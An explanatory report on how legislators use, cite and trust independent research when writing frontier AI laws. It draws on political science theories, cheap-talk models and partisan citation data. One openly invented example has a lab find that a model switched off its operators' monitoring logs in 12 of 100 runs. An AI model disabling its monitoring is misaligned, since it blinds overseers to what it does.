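# How legislators use independent research to justify positions on frontier AI regulation

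## What does it mean to say that a legislator uses research?

Legislators who write laws on artificial intelligence cite a good deal of research, including test results from outside laboratories, academic papers, surveys of experts and reports by government institutes. Political scientists call this "research use", a term that covers very different acts. One legislator may rewrite a clause after reading a study. Another may come to see a problem differently because of the study but vote as she would have anyway. A third may quote it to support a bill he introduced the year before. Most of what scholars know about these acts comes from older subjects such as energy, health and immigration, because laws on frontier AI are recent.

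Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model no longer counts as frontier AI once better ones overtake it. A statute needs a threshold that a court can apply, so drafters have usually based it on the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. A large developer whose model exceeds the threshold typically has to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, disclose test results when it releases a model, and report serious safety incidents to a public body. Some laws also protect employees who report dangers, and some bills would require an outside audit.

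This report uses "research" in roughly the sense that Boswell's *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009) adopts from the policy scholar Diane Stone: codified professional work by academics, think-tank experts and policy analysts. Research is independent when it does not come from the regulated company, the bill's sponsor or a paid advocate, though independence comes in degrees. A university team that uses a public grant to test a freely downloadable model needs neither the developer's permission nor its money. An institute that tests an unreleased model is less independent because it needs the developer's permission and often has to accept its terms. The developer's own safety report is not independent. Legislators define research a little more loosely than scholars do. *Putting meat on the bones of data* (2023), published in Evidence & Policy, reports that some of them include anecdotes,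 although an Indiana legislator who found stories useful for explaining an issue added that "they're not primary".

### Where research appears, and who puts it there

A study can enter a bill's record at about seven points, and the person named on the document often did not write it.

| Place | Who usually writes it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Findings: opening clauses that state the facts behind the law | The sponsor's staff and the legislature's drafting lawyers, often from an advocacy group's draft | Courts, agencies, colleagues |
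| Sponsor's memorandum: a statement of purpose and justification that accompanies the bill | The sponsor's staff, with material from supporters | Colleagues, the governor |
| Committee analysis, or in Congress the committee report | The committee's professional staff | Committee members before a vote, later the whole chamber |
| Witness statement | The witness or the witness's employer | The committee, the press |
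| Questions at a hearing | Committee and personal staff, with suggestions from outside groups | The witness, the cameras |
| Floor speech | The member's staff, from talking points | Colleagues, voters |
| Press release | The member's press office, often with quotations from allied groups | Journalists, voters, donors |

Documents that explain proposed laws have different names in different legislatures. Government departments write explanatory notes for British bills, and in the European Parliament the member in charge of a proposal adds an explanatory statement.

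When a newspaper reports that a senator relied on a study, the senator may have first encountered it in a speech drafted by someone else, who is usually not a scientist. *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, an insider's account in Issues in Science and Technology, describes offices where one or two legislative assistants serve as the "science people", often without scientific training and on top of other duties. For *Science communication in Congress* (2023), Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues interviewed 58 staff members with energy, natural resource and science portfolios between 2017 and 2019. *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*, a later article by members of the team in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that scientific information was relevant to more than 90% of the issues these staff handled. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*,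 a summary of the study for animal advocates, reports that close to 60% of them nonetheless had trouble explaining science to outsiders.

### Weiss, Whiteman and Boswell

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, did most to break the idea that use means a decision-maker reading a report and acting on it. In an article of 1977 that Conaway has recommended to educators, she wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems." Two years later, in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she separated seven meanings:

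- Knowledge-driven: a discovery creates an opportunity, and policy follows it.
- Problem-solving: a decision-maker lacks a fact, and a study supplies it.
- Interactive: researchers are one voice among many in a long back-and-forth.
- Political: positions have hardened, and research serves as ammunition.
- Tactical: what counts is that research exists or is under way, whatever it finds. "We are waiting for the study" is a good way to put off a decision.
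- Enlightenment: ideas from many studies seep into the way people think about a problem, usually with no single study to credit.
- Intellectual enterprise: research and policy both respond to the wider thought of their time.

In interviews for *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (1989), Weiss found that committee staff knew of a great deal of analysis and used it mainly for political advantage. They also took it seriously as a warning of trouble and as guidance on particular issues. But she saw little sign of the "enlightenment" she had made famous, in which research leads people to rethink a problem.

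David Whiteman's *The Fate of Policy Analysis in Congressional Decision Making* (1985) had already proposed a simpler scheme for congressional committees, sorting uses of analysis by how firmly users have committed to a position. In substantive use, they have no firm position, and the analysis helps them form one. In elaborative use, they have settled the general direction, and the analysis helps them fill in or refine the details. In strategic use, they have settled their position and want support for it. Akerlof credits Whiteman with the term "strategic use", according to Fancy Comma's *Comparing Scientists’ and Non-Scientists’ Use of Science in Congress* (2024).

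By the early 2000s the UK civil service was spending around £1.4 billion a year on policy research, and officials regularly ignored the results. Electoral pressure, overstretched staff and irrelevant studies help explain why officials ignore research, but not why they keep paying for it. To explain the spending, the British political scientist Christina Boswell argued that research has two symbolic functions besides the instrumental one. It can legitimise an institution, because a ministry or committee that visibly consults experts looks competent whatever the experts conclude. It can also substantiate a position, by lending weight to one side's preference and undermining a rival's. Writing on an LSE blog in 2014, she judged that much, and probably most, of the research that policy-makers used on immigration in Britain, Germany and the European Commission served one of these two functions.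 She thought the pattern might be weaker in more technical fields. Frontier AI is both technical and fiercely contested, so it is unclear whether the pattern would be weaker there.

In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell (2008) also predicts that substantiating use should flourish when people disagree about the policy but accept evidence as a legitimate way to settle the disagreement. If everyone thinks that values or popular support should decide, citing a study helps very little. Boswell developed the theory for bureaucracies, where she expects an agency that uses research instrumentally to have no particular interest in telling anyone. Legislators publicise nearly everything they do, so publicity is a less reliable indicator of how research is used in a parliament than it is in a ministry.

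The three vocabularies overlap but don't match exactly. Weiss's political use, Whiteman's strategic use and Boswell's substantiating use are nearly the same. The term "tactical" can mislead, because some later researchers apply it to any use of research that justifies an existing preference. Boswell classes enlightenment as "instrumental" because it still affects policy in the end. Three terms are enough for most purposes. Instrumental use changes a decision or the content of a bill. Conceptual use changes how a legislator understands a problem, without deciding a particular vote. Strategic use defends or advances a position that the legislator already holds.

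### One invented result in six hands

Suppose an independent laboratory runs a frontier model 100 times on routine office tasks and reports in March that, in 12 of those runs, the model switched off the logging software its operators use to monitor it. (This result and everything that follows from it here are invented.) A state senate is considering a bill, introduced in January, that would require developers to report serious incidents once a model is on sale.

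Senator Adams uses the laboratory's report instrumentally. She has not decided whether the duty should start earlier when she reads it. She concludes that the danger begins before any sale, and wins an amendment that extends the duty to models that developers run only in-house. Senator Brown's use is conceptual. He had thought of AI risk as criminals misusing a product, but after reading the report he starts asking whether operators can see what their own systems do. He still votes against the bill because of its cost to small firms, but two years later he puts the same question into a law on government purchasing.

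In April, Senator Cruz, the bill's sponsor, tells the chamber that the model disabled its monitoring in 12 of 100 runs. Senator Dean, who opposes the bill, cites the same report to argue that voluntary testing works, because nothing went wrong in 88 runs and the laboratory caught the other 12. Both uses are strategic. The committee chair issues a press release about having "consulted independent experts" but leaves out what they found, which is Boswell's legitimising use. Cruz's staff use the logs of those 12 runs to tighten the bill's definition of an incident. This changes the bill's text but not Cruz's position, and Whiteman would call it elaborative use.

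In the public record, Cruz, Dean and the chair all cite the laboratory. Adams may or may not mention it when she moves her amendment, and Brown never does. Adams and Brown are the two senators whose thinking the report changed, yet they could easily be the two who leave no trace of it. The presence or absence of a citation therefore cannot show whether research influenced a legislator.

### Telling the uses apart

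Researchers therefore look for evidence beyond the citation. The most obvious check is whether the legislator took the position only after the study appeared. Cruz fails this check because he took his position earlier. But public dates can mislead in either direction, since legislators may form a position months before they announce it. A member who announced her position before the study was published may have already read a draft. Another who announced hers afterward may have promised a colleague her vote long before the study she credits.

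Successive versions of the bill provide evidence that is harder to fake. If the in-house clause appears a week after the laboratory's testimony and closely follows its recommendation, instrumental use becomes plausible. It is still not proven, because amendments also result from bargains and lobbying, and a sponsor can cite a study afterwards to support a change made for other reasons.

Research use is strategic when the legislator would not have cited the opposite finding. Had the laboratory seen no tampering in a hundred runs, Cruz would probably have kept quiet and Dean would have read out the result in full. Nobody can observe what a legislator would have done, but interviews and a long run of texts help somewhat. *Evidence use in pesticide policymaking* (Reber, Ingold and Stamm, 2026) analyses 10,642 paragraphs on pesticides from 1,738 Swiss parliamentary documents to examine how lawmakers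 strategically used evidence about harms and remedies. A member who over many years never cites an unwelcome study is probably choosing studies by their conclusions, and The Journalist's Resource describes signs of such selection along party lines in the United States. The cleanest method is an experiment that randomly selects which legislators receive a study.

Two large studies of Congress show how much the results depend on the choice of test. Akerlof and colleagues asked staff about the main issues they handled and whether the office already had a position on each. Faunalytics reports that 73% of use was strategic and 19% substantive. The shares were similar, at 68% and 18%, among scientists on year-long fellowships in congressional offices, whom the team surveyed separately, so a lack of scientific training does not seem to explain the low substantive share. Researchers who coded 786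 congressional bills, hearings and floor debates on childhood obesity from 2000 to 2014 found nearly the reverse. The William T. Grant Foundation's *One more take on the conceptual use of research evidence* reports that, of 6,684 instances of research use, 68% were conceptual, 13% were instrumental and only 12% served to justify existing preferences.

Both findings may be right, since energy and climate divide the parties more than children's weight does. But the methods also differ in ways that raise one estimate of strategic use and lower the other. If an office already had a position on an issue, Akerlof's team classed its use of science on that issue as strategic. In the same data, at least 71% of staff used science to develop or amend legislation whether or not the office had a position, and some of that must be the elaborative use that Whiteman kept separate. The obesity researchers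 worked from public texts, which seldom reveal what a speaker believed beforehand. A coder who reads a member's explanation of a health problem will tend to see an effort to inform, even if the member made up her mind years ago. The true share of strategic use in Congress probably lies between 12% and 73%, which is a very rough estimate.

The congressional audit office, GAO, used an even looser definition in *Use of Policy Information and Analysis in the Congress* (1981), which counted analysis as used if decision-makers were aware of it when they decided. By that standard, all six people in the invented senate used the laboratory's report. Ouimet (2023), in *For what purposes is research evidence used in legislatures?*, reviewed 21 studies, most of them American. Most of the 21 observed symbolic or tactical use, but that does not show how often legislators use research in those ways.

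### Why citing research for a settled position can be honest

Using research strategically need not be shabby. Voters elect legislators partly for the positions they already hold. A member who campaigned on regulating AI developers, and then looks for the best evidence that regulation is necessary, is doing what a barrister does for a client, with opponents there to argue the other side. Whether the model disabled its logging in 12 runs does not depend on when Cruz made up his mind. By citing the report, he also gives Dean something to check and attack, which an appeal to principle alone would not.

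Empirical studies have uniformly found that policy analysis has little independent effect on what Congress decides, but Patashnik (2019) argues in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis* that critics who condemn Congress for this hold it to an unrealistic standard. Nancy Shulock had argued in *The paradox of policy analysis* (1999) that analysis has legitimate uses other than solving problems, and she found support for that view in how congressional committees used it between 1985 and 1994. Karen and Bret Bogenschneider describe interviews with state legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They report that a study is useful in negotiation only if adversaries as well as allies find it credible, and that members of the minority party turned to research more often because they had few other ways to win.

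If every member cites research accurately but only from one side, a voter who hears just one of them will get a false impression of the evidence as a whole. Some strategic use is also plainly dishonest. Cruz can honestly say that the model switched off its monitoring in 12 out of 100 runs, but not that it does so routinely, and he should not hide a second test that he knows found nothing. Even if he describes the model correctly, he is lying if he tells the chamber that the March report convinced him to introduce a bill he had already introduced in January.

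## Why do legislators rely on research they cannot check themselves?

Nobody in the invented senate could have checked whether the model really switched off its logging. That would have required access to the model, enough computing power to repeat the 100 runs, and staff who could read the logs. Legislators are in this position most of the time. Christian Fong, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, said on a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he once read some congressional bills and tried to decide how he would vote. He could not make sense of about three quarters of them, though he knew his own opinions and had no election to worry about. One of his examples was a bill on the sea life that drift nets catch by accident, an issue on which being a conservative or a liberal is little help.

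On such votes, members follow colleagues who know the subject, which political scientists call cue-taking. Fong tested this on members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else in Congress was changing. Colleagues who had been cosponsoring a new committee member's bills went on to vote with that member about four more times in the session. This increase is larger than it sounds because these pairs already voted together 73% of the time.

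Following a colleague saves effort. It doesn't explain why a member who already knows how she will vote should want a study as well.

### Something to say to the voters

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the American political scientist David Mayhew asked how members would behave if they cared only about re-election. He argued that they would spend much of their time on position-taking, which means making public statements and casting votes so that voters, donors or colleagues can judge them. Because the reward comes from the statement itself, a member can gain from demanding controls on dangerous AI models even if her bill never leaves committee.

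Citing a study takes a legislator almost no effort and adds weight to her statement on AI regulation. For this purpose, the study should come from an institution with a respectable name and contain a number that fits into one sentence. The number's accuracy matters to her mainly if an opponent is likely to expose a mistake. Checking the research would therefore be a poor use of her time, beyond making sure that it won't embarrass her.

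John Kingdon's *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973) drew on interviews with House members about particular votes. Members thought a good deal about how they would explain those votes at home, and a member who could not think of a good explanation might vote the other way. A study gives members an explanation they can cite. Suppose two senators vote for the duty to report AI incidents, one from a district full of software companies and the other from a district where people already fear AI. On Kingdon's reasoning, the first senator needs the laboratory's report far more. Mayhew's reasoning suggests the opposite, because members advertise popular positions most loudly. A researcher could test this without access to private conversations by comparing how often members cite studies for votes their districts like and for votes their districts dislike.

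### Why a chamber lets its committees specialise

Legislators set up committees that spend months on one subject, which suggests they want more than quotable material. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) explains committees as a way for the whole chamber to gain knowledge, an account political scientists call the informational theory of committees.

Their model has two players, a committee and the "floor", meaning the majority of the whole chamber. A law's outcome is the policy plus something that nobody knows in advance:

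outcome = policy + ω, where ω may be any number from 0 to 1 with equal probability.

Gilligan and Krehbiel illustrate this with farm income. The policy is the change in government subsidies, ω is the change in what farmers earn from everything else, and the committee wants a larger total than the floor does. The committee can choose to find out ω, which in practice takes hearings, subpoenas and staff time. The floor sees whether the committee has done this work but not what it found. The committee then proposes a bill.

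If the committee has not studied the issue, the floor ignores its bill and sets policy for the average case. If it has, the floor wants to infer ω from the bill, but the committee has a reason to make farmers' other income look small. The floor can therefore believe the committee only up to a point, which depends on how much their aims differ. Gilligan and Krehbiel borrowed a model from economics to find that point.

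### Advice from an expert who wants something different

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed expert who advises a decision-maker with slightly different aims. Economists call such advice cheap talk, because the expert can say anything without direct penalty and the decision-maker cannot verify it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a graduate course at MIT, works through the simplest version of the model, which adapts easily to AI.

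Suppose that the right strictness for a reporting rule lies somewhere between 0 (no rule) and 1 (the strictest imaginable). A legislator thinks every value equally likely. A safety group has tested the models and knows the right value, θ. The legislator wants a rule, a, that equals θ, while the group always wants one that is stricter by a fixed amount b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and its own ideal:

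legislator's loss = (a − θ)²  
group's loss = (a − θ − b)²

Exact figures are useless to the legislator here because the group would adjust them to offset any correction she made. If she took them at face value, the group would report θ + b. If she subtracted b, it would report θ + 2b, and so on without end.

Rough statements can survive, though. Suppose the group says only "low", "middle" or "high", and each word stands for a range of values. On hearing a word, the legislator picks the midpoint of its range. The group will use the words honestly as long as it has no reason to swap one for the next, and the temptation is greatest at the borders between ranges. When θ lies exactly on a border, the group must be indifferent between the two neighbouring words, so its ideal rule, θ + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If successive borders are t₀, t₁ and t₂, this means

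t₁ + b = (t₀ + 2t₁ + t₂) / 4,

which rearranges to

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b.

Each range must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, and this has to equal 1, the length of the whole scale. Since w must be more than zero, a report can have N distinguishable levels only if

2N(N−1)b < 1.

If b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three levels, which is small enough, but 1.2 for four, which is too large. So the group can report at most three levels. The lowest range has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the others are about 0.33 and 0.53 wide, which puts the cut points near 0.13 and 0.47. The legislator responds to the three levels with rules of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. At b = 1/4, even two levels are impossible, because the left-hand side is exactly 1. At that bias or any larger one, she learns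 nothing and sets the rule at 0.5 whatever the group tells her.

| Bias b | Distinguishable levels | Cut points | Legislator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 (no information) | none | 0.083 |

With a bias of 1/20, three vague words remove about four fifths of the loss the legislator would suffer if she had to guess, so the advice is useful even though she cannot check it. "Low" narrows θ to about an eighth of the scale, while "high" covers more than half of it. A group that always wants stricter rules can therefore report a small danger much more precisely than a great one.

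The bias also hurts the group. The legislator allows for it, so her rules are on average no stricter than they should be, but both she and the group suffer from the lost precision. The group would be better off if it could commit to telling the truth.

The limit on N is a maximum. In the same model, the legislator may ignore everything the group says, which gives the group no reason to choose its words carefully. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that the most informative outcome is the natural one to expect. Part of their proof was wrong, but Kono and Kandori repaired it in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) and confirmed the theorem.

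A lobbyist who wants the same decision whatever the facts conveys no information by simply saying "vote for this". But even this lobbyist can say something useful by comparing options. In Wolitzky's example, a seller who only wants to make a sale has two goods of unknown quality and can credibly tell the buyer which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds, and both sides gain. Similarly, someone who wants as much AI regulation as possible could be believable about which of two clauses matters more.

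Congress seems to respond to what interested parties say. In *Protection for Free*, Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2011) studied bills from 1999 to 2006 that would suspend tariffs on imported materials. A suspension was significantly less likely when domestic competitors voiced opposition, even when they spent nothing on lobbying.

### When the chamber believes its committee

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the committee is the biased expert. If its aims differ from the floor's by 1/20, its knowledge is worth about 0.067 to the floor by their formula, and the same to the committee. But the committee does all the work of acquiring that knowledge, so it will do it only if the effort, measured on the same scale, is less than 0.067. The two sides together would gain at any level of effort up to 0.135, so a committee left to itself studies too little.

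The floor can improve the committee's incentives by giving up its right to amend the bill. Under this "closed rule", members can only accept the committee's proposal or keep the existing law. The committee gets more of what it wants, so it has more reason to learn, and in extreme cases the floor can infer ω exactly from the bill. Gilligan and Krehbiel conclude that a majority will often gain by restricting itself in this way, provided that the committee's aims are close enough to the majority's and expertise is not too hard to acquire.

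Later work supports the theory's account of trust better than its case for closed rules. In the laboratory experiment in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018), two biased committee members advised a legislature and improved its decisions, though members with more extreme biases conveyed less information. When the biases were milder, the open rule's fairer division of the benefits outweighed the closed rule's expected advantage in information. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* argues on theoretical grounds that when committee members disagree with one another, the chamber can learn everything under an open rule, while a closed rule always wastes information.

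For AI bills, this implies that a chamber will discount even an excellent committee report if the committee consists mostly of enthusiasts for regulation or mostly of opponents. A report signed by members with opposing aims should carry more weight.

### Why ask an adviser who is biased?

A rational legislator may prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one, as the political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985. Imagine a senator who leans against an AI bill and consults a trade association that nearly always opposes regulation. He learns little if the association tells him to vote no, but a lot if it tells him to vote yes, because only strong reasons could have persuaded it to support the bill. A neutral adviser might recommend a yes vote because the bill is only slightly better than the alternative, which would be too weak a reason to overcome the senator's doubts. He would then vote no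 whatever the neutral adviser said, so he would have no reason to ask.

In some circumstances, a legislator who consults only like-minded people may be using his time well. Calvert reached this result without assuming that friendly advice is easier to get or more pleasant to hear. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy, where leaders can learn of a mistake from an unexpected recommendation before they are blamed for it.

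In the Crawford-Sobel model, too, the safety group is most informative when it says "low", against its own bias. Calvert's adviser makes an honest recommendation by its own standards, while the Crawford-Sobel expert chooses what to say to influence the legislator. In both models, the legislator must know which way the adviser is biased.

Choosing advisers is more complicated when the best-informed one is also the most biased. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) find that as the expert's bias grows, a leader with two advisers may drop the politically loyal one to keep the expert truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the expert.

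### Research as free labour

All these models treat research as something that may change a legislator's mind, so they explain badly why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006) start from this fact in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, and argue that lobbyists subsidise these allies with policy analysis, political intelligence and labour.

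A legislator has to divide limited time and staff between AI and the other issues she cares about. If a group supplies material for an AI speech she already planned to give, it saves her office a day's work, and she will spend only part of the saved time on AI. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a simple grant. More often the help resembles a matching grant, which the recipient can use only by contributing something too. For example, a group suggests an amendment, and the legislator tells an assistant to drop other work and draft it with the group. Her opinions stay the same, but her office now does more about AI and perhaps less about other issues.

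Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, especially those who run committees and can get more done with the same help. Lobbyists will leave opponents alone and seldom approach the undecided. Their help will affect how hard members work, so a study that looks only at votes will underestimate its effect. Groups with no money or voters to offer will still gain access to legislators if they do good research. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists also try to change minds, but only when a legislator cares little about an issue, a public vote is likely to decide it, and the result is in doubt. They think these three conditions seldom occur together.

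*What Happens After the Alarm?* (Hall and Miler, 2008) applies the same argument to legislators who challenge government agencies' decisions, which takes a lot of resources and brings little reward. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (Ellis and Groll) adds that policymakers deliberately encourage this help, so a legislator may be short of expertise partly because she expects someone else to supply it.

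In the subsidy theory, a legislator has reason to trust research she cannot check because it comes from people who share her goals and would damage their own cause by misleading her. This is a sensible safeguard against lies, but it does not protect against an error that she and the group share, and it gives neither of them a reason to look for contrary evidence.

Kevin Esterling's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2004) argues that whether groups bring research to Congress depends on how settled the research is. When it is fairly settled, as it was for trading permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the groups that stand to gain have good reason to present it, because it will survive scrutiny by committee staff and rival groups. When knowledge is speculative, they do better with political arguments. Lobbying can therefore make Congress better informed, but only on subjects that researchers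 already understand. Esterling's account implies that groups would present solid research on questions that a test can answer, such as whether a model can find software flaws, and rely more on rhetoric when the question is whether AI could escape human control. A member of Congress who is merely taking positions would quote either the research or the rhetoric.

The accounts differ most clearly on who receives research. If its purpose is persuasion, groups should take it to undecided members, or to weak allies whom the other side is courting. If its purpose is subsidy, they should take it to their strongest allies. The studies of lobbying that Hall and Deardorff review mostly find that groups lobby their allies. That finding is also consistent with Calvert's explanation, in which legislators turn to people who agree with them. Telling the two explanations apart would require observing what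 a legislator does when a trusted ally brings bad news about a bill she favors. Under Calvert's explanation she changes her vote, while under the subsidy theory she only loses that ally's help on the bill.

### When a developer says its own product is dangerous

Some AI developers, including several in September 2026, have told legislators that their models could cause catastrophes and that the law should restrain them. Few legislators can check such a claim, and under the models they can interpret it in two ways.

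On one reading, the warning is credible because it goes against the developer's interest. Companies usually want fewer rules, and a warning may frighten customers and invite lawsuits. Calvert's argument then applies, with the developer in place of the trade association that unexpectedly says yes.

Alternatively, the warning may serve the developer's own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation to keep competitors out. A $2 million audit is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $20 million. A warning also advertises how powerful the product is, and a company that asks for rules early may get to help write them.

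How much a developer's warning should change a legislator's estimate of danger depends on whether she thinks the developer dislikes rules or expects to profit from them. Suppose, using invented figures, that she puts the chance that a model is seriously dangerous at 20%. A developer that dislikes rules would issue a warning 60% of the time if the model were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were safe, so its warning should raise her estimate to 75%. A developer that expects to profit from rules would issue a warning 95% of the time if the model were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were safe, so its warning should raise her estimate only to 23%. If she thinks the two kinds of developer are equally likely and cannot tell which one issued the warning, her estimate should rise to about 31%.

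That last figure is closest to the position of most legislators, so a developer's warning on its own should change their views only slightly. They can learn more from what the developer does.

The amendments a developer requests can help show why it supports regulation. A developer that wants to burden smaller rivals would likely oppose exemptions for them and favour licences or other fixed costs. One that is worried about its own models would likely accept duties that fall mainly on itself, including duties covering models it runs only in-house. A computing threshold like California's spares most small firms, which weakens the case that a developer supports such a law to burden rivals, although the law could still hurt a mid-sized competitor about to cross the threshold. If a developer calls for regulation in public while its lobbyists work to weaken each actual bill, its public statements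 are better explained as position-taking.

Share prices offer another clue if the companies are publicly traded. If a bill protects large developers, their shares should rise relative to those of smaller rivals when the bill becomes more likely to pass.

None of this shows whether the model is dangerous. To judge that, legislators need more than the company's word. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theoretical models of verifiable disclosure, in which a company can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Withholding then becomes suspicious, because a company with reassuring test results would want to show them. A developer can partly achieve this kind of disclosure by letting outside testers examine its model and publish their findings without the developer's approval. Over several models, legislators could also compare the company's warnings with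 the testers' results. If a company gives the same warning about every model it releases, whatever the testers find, the warning gives legislators no information about any particular model.

A model may be as dangerous as its developer says, and the developer may still propose a law that suits its own business. Even if independent tests fully confirmed the danger, legislators would still have to decide whether to pass the developer's bill.

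## Which research do legislators cite, and do opposing parties cite the same studies?

If legislators mostly take research from people who share their goals, as both Calvert's argument and the subsidy theory suggest, opposing parties should cite different studies. Until recently nobody could check this on a large scale, because it meant reading many thousands of documents and looking up every footnote. Researchers can now check it with two databases, Overton, which tracks policy documents and the scholarly papers they cite, and Dimensions, which has records of about 122 million scientific publications.

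*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) combines 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees with 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Together these contain 424,199 references to scientific work. The data cover 1995 to 2021.

### Committees under each party

The share of documents that cite at least one scientific paper rose from less than 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020. It rose under both parties, but documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones, after allowing for the year and the committee. Democratic committees cited more science in 20 of 23 scientific fields and 15 of 17 policy areas. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.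 Furnas and colleagues left out centrist and non-partisan think tanks.

They also compared the change in citations by committees that switched party control with the change over the same period by committees that did not. Committees that went from Republican to Democratic control gained an average of 196 citations, or 0.58 standard deviations, in the congressional term after the switch. They found no such increase when they ran the same calculation for the Congresses before a switch, which suggests that the two groups' citation counts were not already diverging.

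This design is stronger than a plain comparison of the parties, but it rests on few separate events because all House committees change hands together when the House majority changes. In the years covered, Democrats took the House from Republicans in 2007 and 2019 and the Senate in 2001 and 2007, each time under a Republican president. A new majority that wants to investigate the other party's president may hold more hearings, which would produce more citations even if each hearing cited no more science than before. The 1.8 figure is less vulnerable to this problem because it measures whether a document cites any science at all, and it held up when Furnas and colleagues accounted for whether the president belonged to the committee's party.

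Neither figure measures what legislators themselves say. The gap between the parties was widest in documents from committee meetings, which are mostly hearing transcripts and witnesses' written statements. Professors usually footnote their statements, unlike most factory owners, so much of the gap may come from whom each majority invites. The database also labels these documents by the majority party, although the minority normally gets to call some witnesses. It therefore credits those witnesses' citations to the wrong party, which probably makes the parties look more alike than they are.

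### How much overlap would chance produce?

Only 5 to 6% of the scientific papers cited in these documents were cited by both parties. The share is low partly because most papers were cited just once, so they could not have been cited by both. The figure is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much overlap there would be if party made no difference.

Suppose a share p of all citations comes from Democratic documents, and party has no bearing on which papers a document cites. A paper with n citations then has a probability pⁿ that all of them are Democratic and (1 − p)ⁿ that all of them are Republican. The probability that both parties cite it is whatever remains:

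1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 60% of citations come from Democrats and 40% from Republicans, and party doesn't affect which papers are cited, a paper with two citations has a 0.48 probability of being cited by both parties (1 − 0.36 − 0.16). With five citations, the probability rises to about 0.91 (1 − 0.078 − 0.010).

| Citations the paper receives | Both parties cite it, p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
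| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 32% |
| 5 | 94% | 91% | 67% |

So if three quarters of papers had one citation and the rest had two, chance alone would give an overlap of 12% at p = 0.6. Those proportions are invented, but the result is close to the baseline that Furnas and colleagues estimated from real citations. They shuffled the party labels at random, keeping the number of citations that each party made and each paper received, and got an overlap of 12 to 13%, more than double what they observed.

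A paper needs at least two citations for both parties to have cited it, so the comparison is fairer among such papers. In Congress, both parties cited 31.1% of these papers, compared with the 58.7% expected by chance. For think tanks, the figures were 20.5% and 50.6%. Overlap in Congress reached the level expected by chance only for papers with 14 or more citations, the top 0.1%, and overlap among think tanks never reached it. The overlap has stayed fairly stable over time, so recent polarisation can't be the main reason it is low.

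The shuffle treats every citation as a separate choice, but often it isn't. At p = 0.6, a paper with four citations should have citations from both parties 84% of the time. If those four citations come from two analysts who each cite the paper twice, there are only two separate choices, and the figure falls to 48%. Some of the missing overlap may therefore reflect analysts reusing their own reading lists.

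### The same subject with different studies

Parties also cite different papers because they work on different subjects. When Democrats controlled the House Energy and Commerce Committee, it drew heavily on research about abortion, e-cigarettes and guns, while under Republicans it drew on research about insurance costs, opioids and injuries in high-school sport.

To remove this difference, Furnas and colleagues used a language-processing method to pair documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair, on the minimum wage, the left-of-centre Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on employment and labour supply. They cited 62 papers between them, with one in common. The overlap across the matched pairs was about as low as in the full data. Pairs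 from opposite sides also cited less similar science than pairs from the same side, and Democrats still cited more science.

A legislator who reads only one of the two minimum-wage documents cannot tell from its footnotes that it omits half the trade-off. Opposing sides can easily divide the evidence on AI bills in the same way. One side can cite tests of dangerous capabilities and the other can cite estimates of compliance costs for small firms, without either having to dispute the other's numbers.

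Differences in trust may partly explain why one party cites more research than the other. Furnas and colleagues surveyed roughly 3,500 "political elites", including congressional staff, lobbyists, judges, political journalists and company executives.

| Answer | Democratic elites | Republican elites |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scientists completely or partially to create unbiased, accurate knowledge | 96.0% | 63.7% |
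| Trust them completely to do so | 44.1% | 9.9% |
| Rate the National Academies "very trustworthy" on public policy | 61.2% | 22.8% |

Elites of both parties trusted scientists more than likely voters of the same party did, so Republican staff members are more receptive to research than polls of Republican voters would suggest. But the survey measured attitudes and was not linked to the databases of documents, so it is not evidence that a particular respondent's distrust led a particular committee to cite few references.

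Furnas and colleagues found no sign that Republicans cite less science because they use hearings more for grandstanding. Their preliminary check of data on witnesses also found no sign that Republican committees depend more on people from outside universities and research organisations, as they might if they relied on other evidence, such as the experience of businesses. It remains possible that American scientists, who are mostly Democrats, choose topics that interest Democrats, which would leave Republican staff with less to cite.

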